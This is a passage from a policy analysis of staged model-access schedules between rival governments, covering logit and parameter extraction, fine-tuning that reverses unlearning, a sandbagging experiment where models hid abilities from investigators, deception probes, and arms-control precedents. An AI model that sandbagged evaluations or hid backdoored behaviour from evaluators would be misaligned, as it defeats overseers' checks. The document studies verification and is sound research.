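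This was the first precise theft of parameters from a deployed language model, but it was small. The researchers saw no obvious way to get beyond the last layer and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. They left open whether such attacks threatened developers more than distillation already did. Two years later, developers appear to have lost much more to the distillation campaigns.

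After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, but they did not close every leak. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that even a service that returns only text can leak information about its logits through rounding errors, as long as customers can still add biases. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how log-probabilities can also help an attacker reconstruct a developer's hidden prompt.

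Companies already sell much of this access. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists services from OpenAI and Google that return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Alibaba's Qwen returns up to five. DeepSeek also allows 20, though possibly not for its reasoning models. An earlier survey, *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), found that eight of 14 major vendors returned log-probabilities in practice. A host could give a visitor the top 20 log-probabilities but no control over the biases. The attack cost about ten times less when the attacker had both, so this would remove its cheapest version. The log-probabilities would still make each answer more useful for distillation, so the host would need to limit the number of queries here too.

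### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning shows whether a developer has removed an ability or only hidden it. Che and colleagues trained 65 versions of a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to forget knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They used eight methods to remove the knowledge, then tried to recover it with five kinds of attack that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

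On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt. The original model answered 70 per cent of the test questions correctly. One removal method cut this to 24 per cent, about the score expected from guessing. The best prompt raised it to 38 per cent, and the most effective change to the model's internals raised it to 71 per cent. Sixteen training steps or fewer were enough to undo the leading removal methods.

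The gap was a little smaller in a harder comparison, where fine-tuning matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's own prompt attacks on 60 of the 65 models. All the models were derived from one small model, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. But fine-tuning's advantage still matters for arms control, because if two governments promised to remove certain knowledge from their models, a host could present one that passed every query test and still held nearly all of that knowledge.

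Fine-tuning also improved the results in the sandbagging experiment. Taylor and colleagues gave the investigators another 80 person-hours and let them train the models. Training on one correct worked example from the relevant test restored the full ability of both cheating models, and the investigators found the cheating model they had missed. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team still judged only two of the five correctly. A visitor can therefore use fine-tuning to learn what a model can do, but a jump in its score is weak evidence that the host lied.

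The host loses more by allowing fine-tuning than by sharing logits. The visitor learns how little training it takes to remove the safeguards, which would help anyone who later stole the model or used a public fine-tuning service. *TamperBench* (2026) cites research showing that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of hostile training steps, while independent testers break the best ones in several hundred. The host can run the training itself and delete the altered copy afterwards, but the visitor then has to hand over its training examples, which may contain the specialist knowledge it least wants its rival to have.

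### Activations and gradients through an interface

At the fifth step, the model stays on the host's machines and the visitor requests internal measurements remotely. The visitor can use activations to build a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern such as deception in the model's internal numbers. Gradients show which small changes to an input would most affect the output, which speeds up the search for prompts that cause trouble.

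In the sandbagging experiment, probes detected deception by one cheating model across many tasks, where questioning had failed. They also wrongly flagged honest models that the first team had trained to overuse double negatives. The investigators found the results hard to interpret and did not know how far to trust them. A host that expected probes could train similar quirks into its own models to confuse the results.

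Che and colleagues measured how much internal tests improve predictions of the damage the worst prompt could do. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.77 with four prompt-based tests, and 0.83 when the four could include fine-tuning or changes to activations. Internal tests help, but they are far from guaranteeing an accurate prediction. The evidence also comes from open models, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed one.

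They consider white-box access the riskiest depth, because activations and gradients help a visitor reverse-engineer a model. Researchers have used gradients to rebuild very small networks almost exactly, but Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods do not work on language models of commercial size. The amount of data is a more ordinary problem. A model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 produces a million internal numbers for every token. At two bytes each, a 2,000-token answer comes with about four gigabytes of activations, while the text takes about eight kilobytes.

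A host can avoid sending most of that by running the visitor's probe on its own machines and returning only the probe's score. The visitor then loses the chance to explore the data freely and notice something unexpected.

### Work on the weights at a controlled site

Visitors at a secured site can combine all the earlier methods, repeat tests as often as they like and follow up a surprising result the same day. They can examine the filters separately from the model. If they find a hidden ability, they can look for the internal features that control it. But failing to bring out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, and visitors learn nothing about a second model the host keeps elsewhere.

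At worst, the host loses the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive, and the host cannot take back a copy once it has left the site. If the site works as intended, visitors leave with only a written report that the host has read and whatever they can remember. They cannot memorise a terabyte of data, but they might remember the model's general design, an engineering trick or a weakness in its safeguards.

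### Documents and time

Two governments could agree on all six steps and still learn very little, because the steps measure only depth of access, one of Charnock and colleagues' three scales. The other two are information and time. The information scale covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, its own test results and its safety measures. A host can disclose each of these at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level.

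If an agreement promises activations and gradients but does not mention documents or deadlines, the host can keep every term by opening the connection for five days and supplying nothing else. The visitors will not have seen the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, so they may mistake an instruction to refuse for a lack of knowledge. Without a list of dangerous subjects in the training data, they won't know where to look first. They also won't know which tools the model normally has, and a model that can run programs may do far better than the same model answering questions.

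According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. The first stage of the sandbagging experiment was also short, at 160 person-hours, or one working week for a team of four. The investigators had prepared most of their methods beforehand and could measure activations, but they still got four of the five models wrong. Deeper access can make a short deadline harder to meet, since each new method takes time to set up.

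More access on one scale can partly make up for less on another. With log-probabilities, evaluators need fewer samples, and with good documents, they do not have to rediscover what the developer already knows. But even full documentation would not reliably lead them to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger.

Sharing documents is also risky for the host. A detailed account of how a developer chose and cleaned its training data could help a rival build a better model, perhaps more than a week of access to the model's activations would. Records of dangerous tests may contain dangerous information. The least risky alternative for the host is to give an assurance without evidence. For example, OpenAI once told METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement has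 some value when it comes from a company with a reputation to protect, but a hostile government could give a false one with little to lose.

Each step should specify the permitted operations, the documents due beforehand and the number of working days. The days should count only while the connection works. The agreement should also fix the model version, since developers may change the model substantially during a 20-day test.

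### Ordering the steps by what leaves the host

The usual sequence runs from black-box to white-box access, on the assumption that the host loses more as access deepens. That is probably right when the host takes no precautions, because someone who can copy the weights doesn't need to distil the model. When the host does take precautions, the steps rank differently by how much the host loses.

Remote queries without safeguards can give visitors a lot of training data. To check for seven dangerous behaviours that each appear about once in 10,000 attempts, visitors who can read only text need about 210,000 queries, more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. At 2,000 tokens each, they take home 420 million tokens of answers and reasoning, or about 1.7 gigabytes of text. They would vary the wording of their questions to test the model properly, and this variety also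 makes the text better training data.

At the controlled site, the same team studies the weights and takes home a 50-page report of about 150,000 characters, which the host has read. The answers to the team's queries contained more than 10,000 times as much text, but one page about a clever training method could be more valuable than many thousands of routine answers.

The table applies the same reasoning to all six steps. The ranking is a rough judgement and depends on the precautions in the second column.

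| Usual place | Access and precautions | What the host still loses | Place by likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 queries to the public product | Little beyond what customers can already collect | 1 |
| 3 | Top-20 log-probabilities for 5,000 queries, safeguards on, no control over biases | Slightly richer material for distillation | 2 |
| 5 | Probes on activations, run by the host, with only scores returned | Hints about the model's internal workings | 3 |
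| 6 | Weights at a site from which only a reviewed report leaves | What visitors remember, plus a small chance of losing everything | 4 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning by the host, then 10,000 remote queries to the altered copy | Ways around safeguards; some dangerous answers | 5 |
| 2 | 210,000 remote queries without safeguards, reasoning visible | A large training set and unrestricted help | 6 |

Unfiltered queries move from second place to last. The host could move them back toward second place by strictly limiting their number, but with 10,000 queries, a team looking for just one of those rare behaviours would have only a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. It would be better to hold the unfiltered sessions at the controlled site as well, where the visitors could ask as many questions as they liked but would leave the transcripts behind.

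The site's place in the table depends on its security. Suppose the host would lose the model's entire value if someone stole the weights, and visitors remember nothing important. The site is then a better choice than remote queries only if the chance of theft is smaller than the share of the model's value that a rival could copy through the queries. If the queries would give away 5 per cent of the value, the chance of theft has to be below 5 per cent. A government would have to guess both numbers, and a cautious one might refuse even a small chance of losing everything at once.

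These results weaken the case for a schedule that grants deeper access at every step. Two governments could instead begin with public queries and a limited number of log-probabilities, then introduce each riskier permission at a controlled site and allow it over a remote connection only later, if at all. They would have to build and inspect the sites before they learned much about each other's models, so the early steps would be slower and more expensive. Visitors would also have to run their most sensitive tests on their rival's machines.

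## Why might starting small build trust, and when does it fail to?

Ordering the steps from smallest to largest likely loss limits what a dishonest visitor can take early on. The host also needs to know whether a visitor that behaves well at the low-stakes steps will behave well at the high-stakes ones. Psychologists and economists have worked on versions of this problem since the early 1960s, some with the nuclear arms race in mind.

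### Dividing a bargain into small parts

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the basic argument for small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two parties each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other gives the same. Whoever pays first may find that the other never pays, so perhaps neither does. If they divide the money into many small contributions, a party that cheats saves only one contribution and loses the rest of the deal. Each can also test the other's good faith by risking a small sum, and stop as soon as the other stops.

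Starting small can work even if the parties dislike each other, but only while each expects further contributions from the other. When only the last contribution remains, a party loses nothing further by withholding it. This hardly matters with money, because the last contribution is as small as the others.

Access to a model is harder to divide into small steps. A host could release 210,000 unfiltered queries in batches of 5,000 and check for misuse after each batch. It cannot do the same with the weights, because a thief who defeats the site's security can copy the whole model at once. The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest at the end of the schedule, when a cheat has the least future access to lose. Two governments could reduce this temptation by agreeing to repeat the visits for each new generation of models, so that a thief would lose access to all later models.

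### Osgood's unilateral first moves

Schelling's parties have already agreed to trade, but the American psychologist Charles Osgood asked how two hostile governments could begin when neither would sign anything. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One government makes a small conciliatory move on its own, then makes larger ones if the rival responds. According to a commentary from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the first move should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country making it, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

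Osgood's main rules, arranged in the order a government would use them, are roughly these:

1. Keep enough nuclear and conventional force to deter an attack throughout.
2. Announce each move publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
3. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how.
4. Carry out the move on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
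5. Make the move unambiguous and easy to verify.
6. Continue for a considerable time, even without an answer.
7. Vary the type and place of the moves, so that the concessions don't all weaken the same defence.
8. Take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

An access schedule departs from GRIT's fourth and sixth rules. Under a schedule, Washington opens a model because Beijing opens one too, and it stops if Beijing stops. Under GRIT, Washington would let Chinese evaluators question a model on a pre-announced date, and might do so several times before getting anything in return. The schedule protects the host better, but a matched step reveals less about motives, because even a hostile government might open its own model to examine its rival's. Opening a model without a promise of access in return is better evidence of goodwill, so GRIT may be most useful before a schedule starts.

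Freeman (2025), in *Toward a 'Reassurance Spiral' in US–China Relations*, recommends something similar for the two countries. Each would begin with unilateral actions that are politically easy at home, and the stronger country would usually go first. Most of the easier actions on Freeman's list need little more than a statement from a leader. Freeman rates pursuing an agreement on military AI as high-cost for Washington, where a president who reversed course on AI controls could be accused of going soft on Xi, but rates talks on guidelines for military AI as low-cost for Beijing. An offer to negotiate would therefore be stronger evidence of a change in policy if it came from the United States.

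### How costly a gesture must be

It is easier to win domestic support for low-risk first moves, but a hostile government can make them too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) addresses this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, arguing that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A gesture is informative only if an untrustworthy state would have found it too risky to make.

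*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents a later version of Kydd's model as a two-round game. In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. The payoffs below are for the second round.

| What happens | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
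| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A benign player does best when both cooperate, while a hostile one does best by exploiting a cooperating partner. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, so a small α means a small first step. The probability each player assigns to the other being benign is t.

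Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round, hostile ones defect, and everyone draws the right conclusion. A hostile player that defects immediately expects 2αt, because it exploits a benign partner once and then gets nothing more. If it pretends to be benign, it expects t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α, because it can exploit a benign partner in the more valuable second round. Defecting immediately is at least as good when

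α ≥ 2t

A benign player that cooperates expects t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α, and one that defects expects αt. If t is below one half, cooperating is at least as good when

α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

When the level of trust, t, is one third, the first round can be from two thirds as important as the second to twice as important. When t is 10 per cent, the first round must be between a fifth and a quarter as important. Kydd concludes from the model that a suitable first step exists however little two states trust each other. But the range is very narrow when trust is low, and no government knows its rival's payoffs well enough to be sure of choosing a step within it. A cautious government may choose a step that is too small, which a hostile rival will honour as readily as a benign one.

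### A host's confidence, step by step

The same problem appears if we follow one host through a schedule. Suppose full access gains the host 3 if the rival is honest and loses it 9 if the rival is not. With confidence p that the rival is honest, the host can expect

3p − 9(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 9/12, or 75 per cent. The host starts with p at 50 per cent, so it shouldn't grant full access yet.

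Now suppose that at each early step there is a 0.4 probability that a dishonest rival would cheat and the host would catch it. An honest rival always has a clean record, while a dishonest one gets through each step cleanly with probability 0.6. By Bayes's rule, the host's confidence after n clean steps is

pₙ = 1 / (1 + 0.6ⁿ)

This raises the host's confidence to 62.5 per cent after one step, 73.5 after two and 82 after three, which is enough for full access. But if the host knows that any dishonest rival would wait for the weights before cheating, a clean record leaves its confidence at 50 per cent. The middle column below is for a host that thinks there is an even chance that a dishonest rival would wait.

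| Clean steps so far | Dishonest rival may cheat early | Even chance that it waits | It always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 55.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 59.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 62% | 50% |

Adding more steps would not help in the middle case, where confidence can never rise above 67 per cent. In this example, if the host thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that a dishonest rival would wait, no number of clean steps can justify full access.

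A clean record is also weaker evidence when detection is poor. The figure of 0.4 combines the chance that the rival cheats with the chance that the host notices. If better concealment cut it to 0.2, the host would need five clean steps instead of three.

An early step therefore has to offer enough to tempt a dishonest rival, but little enough that the host can bear to lose it. In the example, the host would lose 3 on average if it granted full access immediately. If it first runs three early steps that a dishonest rival might fail, 78 per cent of dishonest rivals are caught before the final step, and the host gains about 0.5 on average. That gain disappears if each rival it catches has already taken something worth more than about 1.35 to the host, or 15 per cent of the loss at the final step.

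### Why a patient rival waits

In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson models how quickly the stakes in a relationship should rise. Two partners choose the stakes together, and each may secretly be the kind who will eventually betray the other. They generally do best to start small and let the stakes grow. As in Kydd's model, two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first.

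Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, use the example of a manager and a new employee to explain what limits how quickly the stakes can rise. The manager hopes that a bad employee will shirk on a minor project, where it does little harm. But if the manager promotes good performers quickly, a bad employee works hard on the minor project and then shirks on a major one. The manager must therefore either raise the stakes slowly or learn later whom to trust.

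Suppose a rival values a prize next year at 80 per cent of the same prize today. Ignoring what it gains from cooperating in the meantime, it will wait to take the prize whenever next year's is more than 1.25 times as large as this year's. Moving from limited queries to a model's weights would increase the prize far more than that.

The worked example shows the same gap. A theft that will be worth 9 to the rival in three years is worth about 4.6 today. An early step would have to offer more than 4.6 to make the rival cheat at once, but the host can accept losing only about 1.35. The test could still work if the early prize were worth much more to the rival than to the host, or if the rival doubted that the schedule would survive for three years. The risk that a change of government or a trade dispute might end it sooner would make early cheating more attractive.

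A hostile state may also find waiting harder than these models assume. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that states can reassure each other just by keeping up a cooperative public stance, because a hostile state gives something up when it hides its real policy behind one.

The host has more control over how much the rival could gain at the last step. If a secured site cut the host's possible loss from 9 to 3, the host would need only 50 per cent confidence, which it had at the start. The rival would also have less reason to behave well early on just to reach the last step. Spending money to protect that step therefore makes the early steps a better test.

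### What happened in the laboratory

Psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experimental evidence on GRIT in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978. Most of it came from games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Lindskold found that the results broadly supported Osgood's rules. They support the idea that people respond well to someone who announces a conciliatory move and then makes it, but they are weaker evidence about an opponent who only pretends to respond.

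Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested starting small in an experiment. At the University of Wisconsin, 110 students each played 20 two-round prisoner's dilemma games against different anonymous partners. In each round, a player could take a certain number of points or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake was the same in every game, but a computer varied how much of it fell in the second round.

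| Share of the stakes in round two | Players cooperating in round one | Players cooperating in round two | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 points |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 points |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 points |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 points |

Pairs earned most when the second round was worth one and a half times as much as the first, about 5 per cent more than with equal rounds. When the first round was worth only a tenth of the total, most players cooperated in it and then defected, and pairs earned less than when almost everything was at stake in the first round.

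Starting small increased what the players earned together, but cooperation in the first round was a poor guide to behaviour in the second. In games with something at stake in both rounds, 232 pairs cooperated fully in the first round, but only 26 of them did so again in the second. In the rest, at least one player defected. However, the game ended after the second round, so defecting then put no later rounds at risk.

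A follow-up by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, *Building rational cooperation on their own*, let the players propose how to divide the stakes, and a computer picked one of each pair's two proposals. Players gradually moved towards the division that had worked best before, and they earned more with it than players who had received it from the experimenters. This gives some reason to let the two governments negotiate the size of each step themselves, though the players were choosing a single number, not the terms of an inspection.

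Gradual increases also help groups to coordinate. *One Step at a Time* (2020), by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, used a game in which a group project succeeds only if every member contributes. The required contribution was high from the start for some groups, jumped from low to high for others, and rose gradually for a third set. The third set coordinated most successfully once it reached the high level. Hua and Watson cite the experiment as evidence for starting small, but the game has no equivalent of theft. Nobody in it can profit by betraying the others, so players hold back only for fear that someone else will. A gradual schedule could ease that fear between two honest governments but still fail to expose a dishonest one.

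Yoder and Haynes included hostile players in their test of Kydd's model. They gave 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates, benign or hostile roles that were hidden from their partners, with payments to match each role. Players knew the chance that a partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The value of the first round ranged from one fifth to twice that of the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct answer.

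The results were in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was least valuable, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was benign. When the first round was most valuable, they made nearly 85 per cent, but many benign players were too afraid to cooperate at all. Pairs of benign players did best when the first round's value was in between.

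But benign pairs did much worse than the model predicts. With all levels of trust taken together, the share that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40 per cent. Even with high initial trust and well-chosen stakes, it reached only 54 per cent. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even with intermediate stakes. Many players were more suspicious than the evidence justified, and those who defected when they should have cooperated were also worse at guessing their partner's type. A schedule could therefore fail even if both governments meant to honour it.

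### How far students stand in for states

Yoder and Haynes argue that officials probably reason about such situations at least as well as students do. If so, the direction of the results should hold for governments, but the low rates of cooperation might not. They also cite research from 2006 in which military officers and students made different choices and responded differently to uncertainty.

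The differences between the games and a real schedule seem more serious than the differences between the people. The players in these two-round games knew what their partner had done in the first round before they chose again, but a host may never learn whether a visiting evaluator passed its answers to a developer. Each student also made decisions alone, whereas one agency of a government might honour an agreement while another copied the model. The stakes were also much lower, since the students in Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment earned between $7 and $24. The experiments are useful for finding flaws in a theory of trust, but their success rates can't be assumed to hold for Washington and Beijing.

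### The historical claims for GRIT

The best-known case began in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union responded, and by early August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. The Belfer Center commentary treats this as a success for Osgood's method. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood, 2021) also credits the approach to Kennedy and, later, George H. W. Bush.

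Other causes also contributed to the 1963 agreement. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before Kennedy's speech, and Freeman lists that scare and a shared suspicion of Mao's China among the reasons they became willing to reassure each other. They had also been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so it gave up little by making the pledge. Kennedy's speech may have affected the timing and tone of the agreement more than the two governments' willingness to make one.

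In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. Bidgood and Revill show in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026) that the United States gave up little here too, because Nixon's advisers had concluded that the weapons had little military value. His decision helped to produce the 1972 convention banning them. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme. Moscow had formally matched the American step, and Washington had no inspections that could reveal the programme.

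Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests for 19 months from August 1985. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time. According to Bidgood and Revill, Ronald Reagan regarded the halt largely as propaganda. The Americans were in the middle of a nuclear modernisation programme, while the Soviet one had slowed, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". Officials also remembered a Soviet moratorium that began in 1958 and ended abruptly three years later. Gorbachev made things worse by announcing the new halt publicly only a day after telling Reagan about it in a private letter.

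Kydd's theory explains the response well. If Washington thought that a hostile Soviet Union would also have been happy to stop testing, the halt was poor evidence of good intentions. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* uses Gorbachev's broader policy of reassurance as its historical case. That policy later included much larger concessions, such as the cut of half a million troops he announced in 1988.

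Persisting with the halt may still have helped. Some historians cited by Bidgood and Revill think it gradually weakened Western suspicion, and it helped put limits on testing back on the agenda. But relations had begun to improve in late 1984, before Gorbachev took office, and the halt's effect is hard to separate from that of the other changes in Moscow.

The 1991 initiatives brought the fastest response. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, whatever the Soviet Union did. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar measures. Bush had briefed Gorbachev by telephone before the televised announcement, which made the offer harder to dismiss as propaganda.

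However, this exchange is a weak example of starting small. The first move was sweeping, and it came after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the two countries had signed a major arms treaty. Both governments also had other reasons to act. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of the weapons, and both countries needed to save money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Trust between the leaders made the exchange easier, but most of that trust had developed beforehand.

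Bidgood and Revill recommend initiatives that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because a rival is more likely to answer those. This conflicts with part of Osgood's advice, since GRIT begins with moves that a government can safely undo. Access to a model is only partly reversible, because a host can close the connection at any time but cannot take back what the visitor has learned. If the host opened a model before its rival had offered anything, even a short visit would be more convincing than a promise it could later withdraw.

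## Did rivals ever open military secrets to each other in stages?

Few rival governments have let each other study what they most want to hide, as an access schedule would require. Argentina and Brazil went furthest. They opened secret nuclear plants to each other and later created a joint inspection agency. The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. European armies admitted foreign inspectors to their exercises for about 35 years, until Russia stopped cooperating. President Bush's decision to give up tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 is a weaker precedent, because the Soviet Union learned nothing about their design.

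### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil last fought a war with each other in the 1820s, but they kept competing for influence in South America and, from the 1950s, in nuclear technology. By the early 1980s both were working on uranium enrichment without international inspection. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched much further, be used in bombs, so neither country could be sure what its neighbour intended.

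The steps below come from archival documents in the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* and from *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, an account by an Argentine ambassador, Carasales (1995).

| Date | Step | What the neighbour learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Argentina tells Brazil that it can enrich uranium before announcing it publicly | That Argentina had the ability |
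| November 1985 | The two presidents set up a working group on nuclear policy | Official intentions, but little about the plants |
| July 1987 | Brazil's president, José Sarney, visits Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu | What the plant looked like from inside |
| September 1987 | Sarney sends an envoy to say that Brazil can enrich uranium too, before announcing it | That Brazil had caught up |
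| April 1988 | Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, visits Brazil's pilot plant at Aramar; a permanent committee will now meet every 120 days | What Brazil's plant looked like, with regular chances to ask about it |
| November 1988 | The two countries jointly visit Argentina's reprocessing facilities at Ezeiza | How far Argentina had got in recovering plutonium from used fuel |
| November 1990 | New presidents agree on common accounts of nuclear material and reciprocal inspections | How much material each country declared |
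| July 1991 | A treaty creates the joint inspection agency, ABACC | Whether the declared material was where the accounts put it |

Suspicion prompted some of these steps. In May 1985 Argentina's foreign ministry drafted a proposal for mutual safeguards, or checks that neither country had diverted nuclear material to weapons. Over the next five months, Brazilian media reported that the army minister favoured building a bomb, and a Brazilian air force plane left its planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. Argentina made its proposal in November anyway. A Brazilian briefing paper acknowledged that Argentina was ahead in nuclear technology and leaned against mutual inspection, so the presidents settled for the working group.

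In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that someone had dug shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, supposedly for a nuclear test. Argentina's president, Alfonsín, then invited Brazil's president, Sarney, to the uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, knowing that it worried Brazil. The visit was closer to one of Osgood's unilateral gestures than to a matched step, because Argentina showed its plant nine months before it saw Brazil's.

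Sarney brought technical advisers, but the visitors could not audit the plant's uranium or search the country for a second plant. The shafts at Cachimbo were still there when Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu, and Brazil sealed one of them only in September 1990. Carasales points out that until 1989 no document the two countries signed contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding".

Formal inspection came last, partly to reassure other countries. According to Carasales, both governments had realised by 1990 that their friendly visits did not do this. Carasales thinks neither country would have accepted inspectors sent by its former rival alone, and that a two-nation agency with its own staff was easier to accept. But other countries might suspect such an agency of covering for both its members. In December 1991, five months after creating the two-nation agency, ABACC, the two countries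 therefore signed an agreement that also let in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes worldwide.

Trust was therefore mostly a cause of the inspections. The visits had added to it, but much of it came from a wider relationship of which nuclear policy was one part. In 1986 the two presidents had begun a programme of economic integration with protocols on nearly 30 subjects. Carasales doubts that confidence-building limited to nuclear matters can work between countries whose other dealings point to conflict. The same doubt applies to a US-China schedule that covers only AI while the two governments tighten trade restrictions on each other.

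The process began under military rule, though the return of civilian government later helped it. Generals ruled both Argentina and Brazil when the two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980, and Argentina's generals were still in power when they told Brazil about enrichment in 1983. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* attributes the 1980 agreement partly to the dictatorships' shared belief that nobody had the right to restrict their nuclear technology. In a University of Brasília thesis, Pereira (2017) finds that military officers led the dialogue until 1982, and that civilians played a growing part from 1983 but dominated it only from 1988.

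Every visit to a secret plant nevertheless took place under civilian presidents. Argentina's armed forces might have resisted the visits, but defeat by Britain in the 1982 Falklands War had discredited them. Alfonsín's party also disliked nuclear spending and cut it sharply, so Argentina had less to lose by showing its programme to Brazil.

The absence of a real arms race probably mattered more. Carasales says that neither country had ever started a weapons programme. That is open to question in Brazil's case, given the shafts and the "parallel" nuclear programme it ran outside international safeguards. Carasales, a serving diplomat, relied mainly on personal experience and talks with colleagues. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, brought former negotiators together to compare their memories with the documents, and recognised that such witnesses are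 bound to care about their legacy. But neither country had a bomb or expected a war, and both were short of money and at a roughly similar technical level. Ending the competition saved each of them more than secrecy was worth, which is hard to say of the United States and China in AI.

### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union, which did have an arms race, opened much less to each other. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and for most of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

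The accusation depended on a difficult measurement. American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test from the seismic waves it sent through the Earth, using a formula that van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give in this form:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the magnitude that seismic stations record, q is the explosion's size in kilotons, and A and B are constants calculated from earlier tests of known size. Most of those tests took place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. An explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test area, produces a stronger signal, so without a correction the formula overestimates the size of Soviet tests. It also overestimated an American test in Alaska in 1965, giving 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

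In 1977 an official American review panel recommended adding a correction, but one only about half as large as the data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, lawful Soviet tests near the limit therefore kept looking like violations.

Even with the right correction, the estimates were rough. American officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Analysts could do better by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If each kind gives an estimate accurate to within a factor K, and the errors are independent, then Z kinds together are accurate to within a factor of

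F = exp(ln K / √Z)

When K is 2, using three kinds of wave reduces the factor to about 1.5 and narrows the range to 100–225 kilotons. But some of these waves are weak or fade with distance, so the analysts needed stations inside the Soviet Union.

An early attempt to build a seismic station in the Soviet Union failed because of export controls. During talks on a complete nuclear test ban in 1979, the Americans proposed a station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had sent troops into Afghanistan, and new American restrictions on technology transfers covered the equipment, so Washington abandoned the proposal.

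Private scientists succeeded in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary stations around the Kazakh test site. The stations exposed little about Soviet weapons because Gorbachev's halt in testing was still in force, but they let Americans study how the local rock carries seismic waves. In September 1987 the partners set off three large chemical explosions in the area. A bigger network followed in 1988 under an agreement between the academy and American universities, and a comparable number of stations in the United States sent data to the Soviet Union.

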